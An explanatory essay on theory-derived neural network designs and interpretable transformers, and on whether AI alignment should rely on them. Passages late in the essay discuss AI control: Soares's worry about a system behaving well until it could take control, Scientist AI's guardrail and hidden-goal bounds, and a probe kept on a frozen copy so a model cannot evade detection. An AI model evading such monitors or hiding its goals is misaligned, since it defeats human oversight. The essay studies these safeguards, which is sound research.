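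Several developers have used µP, including those of Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM and *YuLan-Mini* (2024). The YuLan-Mini developers adopted it after settings chosen on a small model proved unstable on a larger one. The theory shows how to keep the updates at a suitable size, but that doesn't prove the best learning rate will transfer. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof came in 2026 and covers networks without non-linear functions.

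A fitted formula has since beaten the derived rule in one large test. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained small models with many learning rates and fitted the best rate to the number of weights N and training tokens D:

learning rate = 38.46 · N^(−0.222) · D^(−0.351)

Doubling the data lowers the learning rate by about 22%. In language models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, this formula gave clearly better results than a version of µP extended to depth and training length. Tuning separate learning rates for different parts of the network, as µP would suggest, brought no significant gain.

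LeJEPA applies theory to the training objective. Like earlier methods in its family, it trains a network without labels to give matching descriptions of different views of the same image. A network can meet that goal by giving every image the same description, a failure known as collapse. The earlier methods prevented collapse with tricks such as using a second, slowly changing copy of the network to provide the targets.

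In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the best distribution of descriptions for an unknown future task is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Their objective projects the descriptions onto random lines and penalises any departure from a bell curve. It replaced the earlier tricks with about 50 lines of code. A simple classifier on top of the trained network reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet.

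A year later, Das and Chaudhari showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) that networks trained this way don't reach the derived target. In a test with 64-dimensional descriptions, LeJEPA's penalty accepted 90% of batches that used only 32 of the dimensions. Das and Chaudhari trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to see whether enforcing the target more strictly would help.

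| Objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LeJEPA's original penalty | 78.9% |
| Target enforced more strictly | 80.0% |
| Same, but length and direction may be related | 81.0% |

The two parts of LeJEPA's objective conflict. One part pushes the vectors toward an isotropic Gaussian, in which a vector's length is independent of its direction. The other matches different views of the same image, which is easier for an ambiguous image if its vectors are short. The proof that the Gaussian is optimal doesn't settle whether it is best in practice, because the proof concerns the worst possible task and real tasks have more structure. As with CRATE, dropping one of the theory's requirements helped more than following the theory more closely did.

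Theory has done somewhat better with training methods than with network design. µP came into practical use within a few years, and LeJEPA replaced several tricks at once. ReduNet's formula also worked better as a training objective for an ordinary residual network than as the design for a new one. Training rules have an advantage because researchers can apply them to networks that already work well. But experiments have improved on both µP and LeJEPA.

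### Testing the pattern

The successful designs suggest diagnosing a specific failure in a network that otherwise works, deriving one component to fix it, leaving the weights to training, and dropping any part of the derivation that experiments don't support. Hyper-connections fit this approach best, and the LSTM also fits it well.

Other successes don't fit this pattern. Equivariant networks in physics and chemistry apply a derived symmetry throughout the network, and some work best when they keep it exact. S4 began with a derivation of a whole layer, and Mamba-3's learned λ didn't fix any failure its designers had diagnosed.

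Some designs that failed also fit this recipe. Capsule networks were designed to fix a supposed flaw in pooling and learned their weights by backpropagation. CRATE-α also learned its weights and dropped parts of its derivation, but still trailed the vision transformer. The recipe's last step, dropping the unsupported parts, is also hard to test, because people can say that any design that improved after changes did this.

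The kind of diagnosis may matter more. Theories about how signals travel through a network apply to almost any data, and researchers can check them directly. Hochreiter could calculate how fast the error signal shrinks, and Xie and colleagues measured the amplification before and after their remedy. The case against pooling rested on a claim about what recognising objects requires, and a network with average pooling later beat capsules on distorted digits. ReduNet relied on a theory of what image classes look like, which is much harder to get right than a theory about signals. LeJEPA involved both kinds of theory. Collapse was a real and measurable failure, but the claim about the ideal distribution held up less well.

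Equivariant networks are an exception because they succeed with a theory about the data, though that theory is often an exact law of physics. There are also few cases, and people remember the stabilising methods that worked. Nobody has counted the similar derivations that failed.

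## Do derived designs deliver the transparency they promise?

Derived designs deliver only part of the transparency they promise. Every operation in a design such as CRATE has a stated purpose, but after training it may do something else, and people still have to work out what the network has learned. CRATE's attention maps outline objects better than those of an ordinary vision transformer trained the same way, and the neurons of its deeper language models are slightly easier to explain. The clearest accounts of how a language model does a task come from networks that OpenAI built to be readable but did not derive from a theory. Those networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones.

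### Three promises

The term "white-box" can imply three things: each operation has a stated purpose, it fulfils that purpose in the trained network, and a person can understand what the network has learned. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* argues that each of CRATE's layers is interpretable because it comes from optimising a well-understood objective. Yang and colleagues call this mathematical interpretability and distinguish it from semantic interpretability, which concerns whether the network's features mean anything to people.

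A stated purpose doesn't guarantee the rest. Take an invented layer that should describe a number y as a multiple a of a learned pattern d. The layer improves its current guess by moving a to

a − ½d(da − y)

Suppose y is 1 and the first guess for a is 0, so da misses y by 1. If d is 1, the step moves a to 0.5 and halves the error. If training changes d to 3, the same step moves a to 1.5, so da becomes 4.5 and the error grows to 3.5. The formula and its purpose haven't changed, but the layer now makes the description worse. Even when the step works, a only measures how much of the pattern the input contains. Someone still has to find out what each of the network's thousands of learned patterns represents and how it affects the answer.

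Real networks have similar problems. CRATE's attention step tends to increase the coding rate it is meant to reduce, and capsule networks hardly formed the part-whole trees Hinton wanted. Designers also give up some mathematical clarity for accuracy. Hu and colleagues, for example, object that CRATE's freely learned output matrix "contaminates the framework".

### Objects in CRATE's attention maps

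A vision transformer usually has an extra token that collects information for the final classification. The token's attention map shows how strongly it draws on each patch of the image. Earlier research had found that these maps outline objects when a transformer learns from unlabelled images with the DINO method, but not when it learns from labels. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) found such outlines in a CRATE network trained only to classify.

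They compared the maps with outlines that people had drawn on photographs from PASCAL VOC, and scored each match by dividing the area the two shared by the total area covered by either. On COCO, whose photographs are more crowded, they used a program called MaskCut to pick out objects from the network's internal features. They scored these results by average precision, which rises as the program finds more objects and outlines them more accurately. Both scores have a maximum of 100. The table combines their results with those of Yang and colleagues for CRATE-α.

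| Network | Training | Overlap on PASCAL VOC | Segmentation precision on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Base | Labels | 19.2 | 0.4 |
| CRATE-Base | Labels | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| CRATE-α-Base | Labels | – | 1.1 |
| CRATE-α-Large | Labels | – | 1.4 |
| Vision transformer, Base | DINO | 27.3 | 1.8 |

On COCO, CRATE scored two and a half times as high as the vision transformer, and CRATE-α-Large three and a half times as high. But CRATE-α-Large's score was just 1.4 out of 100, which means it missed or badly outlined nearly all the objects. It is also a bigger network than the vision transformer. At Base size, CRATE-α scored only 0.1 higher than CRATE. An ordinary vision transformer trained with DINO did better than any of them, so changing the training method can help more than changing the architecture.

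CRATE's design makes a difference when the training is the same. Yu, Chu and colleagues swapped its two main parts into a small vision transformer, separately and together. The overlap on PASCAL VOC rose from 14.1 to 22.0 with CRATE's attention, to 18.4 with its sparse-coding block, and to 23.9 with both. This is good evidence that the attention step helps to produce the outlines, but not that it compresses the tokens.

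Some of CRATE's attention heads also seemed to specialise in parts of animals, such as legs, faces or ears. Yu, Chu and colleagues chose these heads by looking at the heads' attention maps, so the examples can't show how common such heads are. An outline shows only where the network draws its information from, not why it classifies the animal as a horse rather than a cow.

### Neurons in CRATE language models

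Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, compared CRATE language models with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. For each neuron, one language model read passages and described what seemed to activate the neuron. Another language model then used only this description to predict the neuron's activity on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, scaled so that a perfect prediction scores 100. Each cell in the table gives CRATE's score first and GPT-2's second.

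| Passages used | 1 layer | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating and random | 3.9 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.8 / 6.3 |
| Random only | 4.8 / 8.9 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 5.1 / 2.7 |
| Short passages | 10.1 / 14.2 | 10.4 / 8.5 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

Bai and Ma emphasise a relative improvement of 103%, which comes from the six-layer models on random passages, where CRATE scored about 6 out of 100 and GPT-2 about 3. With 12 layers, CRATE led by less than half a point on two of the three measures, and with one layer GPT-2 was ahead on all three. CRATE was also worse at predicting text, although its 12-layer version had about a third fewer weights.

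CRATE's poorer predictions probably don't explain its higher interpretability scores. Bai and Ma found that the neurons of their 12-layer CRATE model became easier to explain as it trained for longer and its predictions improved.

They also tested whether CRATE's built-in sparse coding could replace a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train afterwards to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns. If it could, adding an autoencoder should help CRATE little. On short passages, adding one raised CRATE's score by 34.8 points, almost as much as GPT-2's 38.1. On longer passages, it lowered CRATE's score by 10.2 points and raised GPT-2's by 6.5. The built-in coding therefore replaced the autoencoder on longer passages but did little of its job on short ones.

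### Language models built to be readable

Other researchers have designed language models so that people can understand them. In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron is connected to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

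They measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task while the rest of the network was held at its average activity. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

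The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The network made this error, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting a new error is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a neuron. However, the team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers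 Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary transformers.

The Prototype Transformer replaces attention with 32 learned vectors per layer, called prototypes, each with its own channel. Each token adds information to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later tokens read from the channels that match them. Every channel keeps a gradually fading average of the information it receives. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, trained a 12-layer version on a 250-million-token dataset. Its perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a standard transformer.

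Yordanov and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to judge, on a scale of 1 to 10, how clearly the passages that activated each prototype shared one theme. Prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.9 for the best autoencoder features from the standard transformer and 5.0 for its attention heads. Disabling a prototype associated with women reduced the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, but only about 3% on average. They warn against trusting the labels too much, because some prototypes respond to several unrelated themes.

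In the ParityTransformer, each token passes through a short list of active features before it enters the layer's two-matrix block. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, calculate each feature's direction from its index, so the network doesn't have to store the directions in a huge table. Their formula comes from the theory of error-correcting codes and guarantees that any two directions are nearly at right angles. Training can't change this property, but the proof doesn't establish what the features mean.

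In three tests, Mack and colleagues could change the ParityTransformer's answer by editing fewer features than they needed with an autoencoder on an ordinary transformer. But a language model explained the ParityTransformer's features less well, scoring 0.80, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder. The design also doesn't cover attention, and placing the same bottleneck before attention made the features harder to interpret.

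The largest recent example is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added a module just before the output that divides each prediction into contributions from labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. The module shows exactly how much each concept contributed to a predicted word, but not how the transformer underneath arrived at the concepts.

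| Model | Largest scale | Cost | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation, in training and use | More total weights improve both performance and readability, but readability is hard to preserve with more nonzero weights |
| Prototype Transformer | 12 layers | Perplexity 14.3% higher | The gap was 15.0% in a smaller model, but it grows with longer text |
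| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion weights | 8–14 times the training cost | Needs 6.7 times as many tokens, down from 9.4 times in a smaller model |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion weights | Small loss in performance | Roughly constant as computation grew a thousandfold |

The Prototype Transformer's perplexity gap widened from 15% to 34% when the small model's context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens and nothing else changed, though making the model wider helped. The evidence that the ParityTransformer's performance loss shrinks with size comes from only two model sizes. Steerling-8B has the best evidence on scale. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its explanations cover less of the network than OpenAI's circuits do, which probably helps keep the loss small. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey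 from before Steerling-8B, reports that models built for interpretability typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

### Rudin's argument

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and that people should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. Her argument applies most directly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences. On such data, a short list of rules or a simple points system often predicts about as well as a much more complicated model. More generally, she argued that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand.

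Large networks mostly work with data such as images and text. A single pixel means almost nothing, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so the network has to construct useful features for itself. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) cite Rudin in support of building interpretability into language models, but they acknowledge that traditional interpretable models were too limited for complex language tasks. Giving a language model named features also takes a lot of preparation. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues had to extract more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and train a separate model to label the training text.

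Rudin's general reason applies better. OpenAI's sparse networks predicted code as well as its ordinary ones but had much smaller circuits, so a more readable network with the same performance did exist. But finding it took at least 100 times as much computation, and nobody has shown that an equally readable version of a leading language model exists. The OpenAI team acknowledges that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

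### Reading an ordinary network after training

Interpreting a network after training doesn't reduce its performance, and researchers can apply it to their strongest models. But an explanation may reflect the data or the tool more than the network. Mack and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights got explanation scores close to those for trained transformers. In a 2026 experiment, autoencoders with partly random features matched fully trained ones on several common measures.

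These findings also weaken some of the evidence for built-in interpretability. The neuron scores for CRATE and the theme scores for the Prototype Transformer both depend on a language model finding patterns in text, which it may do even when the network being scored has learned little. A better test is to change a component and check whether the output changes as predicted. The weight-sparse, Prototype and Parity transformers all have some evidence of this kind.

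Researchers can also combine the two approaches. The OpenAI team trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translated between their internal signals. When the team changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on another signal had a weaker effect. The ordinary network also had only four layers.

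## Should AI alignment bet on theory-derived designs?

AI alignment means making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Some researchers want to achieve this with systems whose safety follows from a theory. The poor record of derived architectures is a good reason not to make a new architecture the main plan. It is weaker evidence against proofs and training methods that work with ordinary networks, which are mostly what the best-known safety programmes are developing. AI that can prove theorems makes such proofs easier to produce, but people still have to check that a theorem's assumptions match the real world.

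### Why some researchers want a theory

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that people are unlikely to align AI smarter than themselves without a science of how such systems think. His main reason is that developers can't repeat the most important test. They can study a system while it is too weak to do serious harm, but they can't safely find out what it would do once it could take control. He compares this to making a man the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse real power over a country. The man knows the townspeople can still stop him, so his good behaviour proves little. In Soares's view, only a theory could show how laboratory results apply to a system with real power, and the theory would have to be right the first time.

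Soares also thinks regulators can't tell a good safety plan from one that only sounds plausible without a theory. Research that helps people steer a network probably also helps them make it more powerful.

He preferred to stop building more powerful AI altogether, with a new science of AI as the fallback. He did not conclude that people should bet on derived architectures. His argument about first attempts also counts against derived designs, because new theories often fail in untested conditions, as Newton's mechanics does near the speed of light. Several derived designs failed after a much smaller change, from small images to large ones.

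### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and others proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct.

For example, suppose a neural network controls the frequency of a power grid, and x is the deviation from the target. A proof of stability could use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and falls at every step. If the controller always at least halves the deviation, V(x) = x² works, because

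V(next x) ≤ ¼ V(x)

The verifier only has to confirm this inequality for every permitted x, not follow the grid through every possible sequence of events. But if the world model leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the proof doesn't cover that failure.

In more complicated systems, an AI could search for a suitable function while a small trusted program checks the result. Ammann describes this approach in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million.

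The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees. In November 2025 Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI systems for this work. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities.

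The programme moved the £18 million set aside for specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA has therefore retreated from its original ambition for controlling powerful AI, but proofs of correctness have worked well on ordinary software. An earlier American programme used seL4, an operating-system kernel with such a proof, in real systems including a crewed helicopter. The kernel held up under sustained attack by security testers.

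### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), he describes it as "a system that mechanically applies the scientific method". Its core is a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true and is meant to have no goals of its own.

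In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose two main ways to achieve this. The first is to rewrite the training text so that it records who claimed what. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the engineer wrote on this date that the bridge is safe", and the Predictor separately estimates whether the bridge really is safe. This should let the Predictor learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals or mistakes.

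The second is never to reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. It can learn to forecast a bank run, but training gives it no incentive to cause one. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

Separate code, called a guardrail, then uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. Small increases could still add up. If each of 100 answers raised the natural logarithm of the odds by 0.1, and the effects added, the odds would rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore say a real system would also need a limit on the total risk.

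Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose we take all the Predictors that random starting weights could produce and group them by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

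Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, harm requires 100 wrong judgements in conversations with each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

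They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network can have a common cause. If one misunderstanding produced all 10,000 errors, the share could be much closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Tests that find many dangerous Predictors with similar training errors could show that a proposed value of R is too low, but tests alone can't show that R is small. Bengio and colleagues also list the requirements for rewriting the training text but don't give a finished algorithm for doing it.

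LawZero therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger systems built around it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI.

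### Proofs and training methods around ordinary networks

Unlike scattering networks and CRATE, neither Guaranteed Safe AI nor Scientist AI derives the layers of a network. Guaranteed Safe AI puts a world model and a proof around a network without prescribing the network's architecture. Scientist AI changes the training data, the training objective and the code that releases answers. The closest it comes to a derived architecture is a pair of learned components, one that proposes explanations and another that judges how likely they are.

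Capsule networks and ReduNet are therefore an imperfect guide to how well these programmes will do. Theory has a somewhat better record with training methods than with architectures.

LeJEPA is a closer comparison for Scientist AI. Its derived objective trained useful networks, but they didn't reach the ideal distribution the theory described. A trained Predictor might likewise score well on ordinary tests without matching the honest probabilities it was meant to learn. Missing the target was harmless for LeJEPA but could undermine the safety case for Scientist AI.

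### Prosaic alignment and competition

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, set out an opposing approach called prosaic alignment. He argued that advanced AI may come from improving familiar methods, without any deep new understanding of intelligence. If so, safety researchers need techniques that work on such systems, and they can begin testing them on existing networks.

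Developments since then have supported Christiano's premise. General-purpose networks improved so quickly that ARIA dropped its plans for specialised ones. This doesn't resolve Soares's main worry, that techniques tested on today's networks may not keep working on much more powerful ones.

Competition is another problem for derived designs. If a developer adopts a safer but weaker system, it may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the most powerful systems would still be the less safe ones. Some language models built so that people can read their inner workings need up to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones, which few companies would accept.

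LawZero says that Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because honest predictions serve both. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the system could do as much useful work as an ordinary model for the same money. Using the Predictor as a guardrail avoids some of the competition with ordinary models, because it doesn't have to write software or run a business, but it must still interpret what a more capable system is doing well enough to detect danger.

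### How far the record applies

Scattering networks, PCANet, capsule networks, ReduNet and CRATE all fell behind, but five cases can't support much confidence that the next derived design will too. Even if the cases were independent, no successes in five attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%, by the usual 95% standard, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. They aren't independent, since Yi Ma co-wrote the papers behind three of them. Counting each research group once leaves three attempts and raises the limit to 63%.

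The list is also selective. It leaves out successes such as the LSTM and equivariant networks, as well as an unknown number of forgotten failed derivations.

Image accuracy is also a different goal from safety, since a safety design mainly has to prevent rare disasters. A system that makes more ordinary mistakes but reliably stops when it is unsure could be the better choice. Accuracy still matters when safety depends on it, as in Scientist AI, whose guardrail can be no better than its forecasts of harm.

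Users may also accept a known drawback in return for a benefit. DeepSeek, for example, accepted slightly slower training to make its networks more stable. A power company might accept a larger drawback to get a controller that is proven to be stable.

Designers of theory-derived architectures often gained accuracy by departing from the derivation. Developers of a design derived for safety would face the same temptation, and each departure could invalidate the safety guarantee.

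### The odds as a product

For a derived design to make advanced AI safer, it has to be competitive, developers have to adopt it, and its guarantee has to survive training. If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the overall chance is

P(competitive) × P(adopted) × P(guarantee survives)

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, this is 0.05, or 5%. The table shows how other assumptions would change it.

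| Assumption | Competitive | Adopted | Guarantee survives | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| The design only has to be good enough for use as a guardrail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Governments require it | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% |
| The guarantee holds whatever the weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| All three changes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40.5% |

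The record provides evidence mainly about the first factor, and mostly for image recognition. It provides less evidence about adoption. Developers adopted µP and DeepSeek's constraint, but both were additions to networks that already worked, and both made training easier. Their adoption doesn't show how companies would treat a design whose main benefit is safety.

A theoretical guarantee survives training if the architecture enforces it for every setting of the weights. Exactly equivariant networks, for example, stay equivariant whatever they learn. A purpose that depends on what the weights learn is less secure. CRATE's attention step was meant to reduce the coding rate, but in trained networks it increased it. Scientist AI's honesty also depends on what the network learns. Guaranteed Safe AI could avoid this problem by proving properties of the trained network, though such a proof may be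 very hard to find for a large network.

A 5% chance of success can still justify funding research if success would prevent a catastrophe and the research costs little by comparison. Those odds would justify funding a few programmes much more easily than making the whole field depend on them.

### Theory for the networks people already use

Several groups want the benefits of theory without a new architecture. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, proposes to control what an ordinary network learns from each training example. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this intentional design and gives the example of a model training on arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire's tools divide the training update into labelled parts, so a developer could keep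 the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk.

Deleting the "pirate" part of the update doesn't work, because the network learns another way to represent it. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against backpropagation. It also rejects writing networks by hand and thinks its approach is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson.

In one early experiment, Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal signals, to detect made-up statements and reward the model for avoiding them. The probe read a frozen copy of the network, so the model couldn't earn rewards by changing its own signals to evade detection. The method reduced made-up statements and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect such statements in the trained model.

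So far Goodfire can mostly shape fairly simple behaviour. Tools used in training may also stop providing an independent safety check. Goodfire suggests keeping a separate set of tools for testing, but acknowledges that many available tools share the same assumptions.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to ARC Prize) works on dangers too rare to show up in tests. If a model fails disastrously on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, describes its plan to estimate the failure rate from the model's weights and then train the model to lower that estimate.

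ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, meaning roughly that they never rely on unseen cases resembling those already seen. Suppose we check 1,000 of the roughly one billion whole numbers below 2³⁰ and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 52% for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate could start from the assumption that even and odd counts are equally likely and correct only for the numbers checked, which gives 50.000002%.

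ARC calculates how the mean, spread and finer statistics of the signals in simple networks change from layer to layer. For networks with random weights, this estimates the mean output more efficiently, on average, than running the network on sample inputs. But training creates structure that random weights don't have, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to account for it in even one non-trivial example. ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs or on how to define good behaviour. The method is a long way from estimating the failure rate of a leading language model.

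Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more optimistic about theory in general. They expect a "learning mechanics" that would predict how networks train, as physics predicts how objects move. Their evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, useful limits such as infinite width, and simple laws relating a network's error to its size and the amount of training data. They also point to rules such as µP and to similarities between networks trained in different ways.

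Those similarities weaken the case for a new architecture. If convolutional networks and transformers learn much the same things, a theory of ordinary training could cover both. Simon and colleagues hope such a theory will give AI safety work firmer foundations, for example by showing when the assumptions behind interpretability tools hold. But they emphasise accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, and safety often depends on rare failures. They also acknowledge that explaining large language models will take a long time.

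### Could AI researchers improve the odds?

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that volunteers certified the 17-million-line proof within a day. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to trust the AI that found it.

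This is good news for Guaranteed Safe AI, which needs far more proofs than people could write. It also supports the assumption in ARC's example. The Riemann hypothesis implies that whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number balance almost as closely as heads and tails would in fair coin flips. For a trained network, though, researchers would first have to work out what to prove.

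AI helps most where answers are easy to check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where AI can generate and check large numbers of candidates, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Research on derived architectures falls in between. Training a small network is quick, but results on small images have often been a poor guide to performance at scale. Testing whether a very powerful system stays safe when it could take control is much harder, which is the problem Soares raised.

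Automated search can speed up research on empirical designs too. If AI doubled the chance of a competitive derived design from 20% to 40%, but a faster race halved the chance of adoption, the overall chance would still be 5%.

Some researchers object that AI will understand itself before people do, which would make human theory unnecessary. Simon and colleagues reply that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI, unless they trust AI to oversee itself. Proof checkers reduce the need for trust because they reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. But a valid proof can rest on a bad definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that finding a definition that a powerful system couldn't exploit would arguably already solve the alignment problem.
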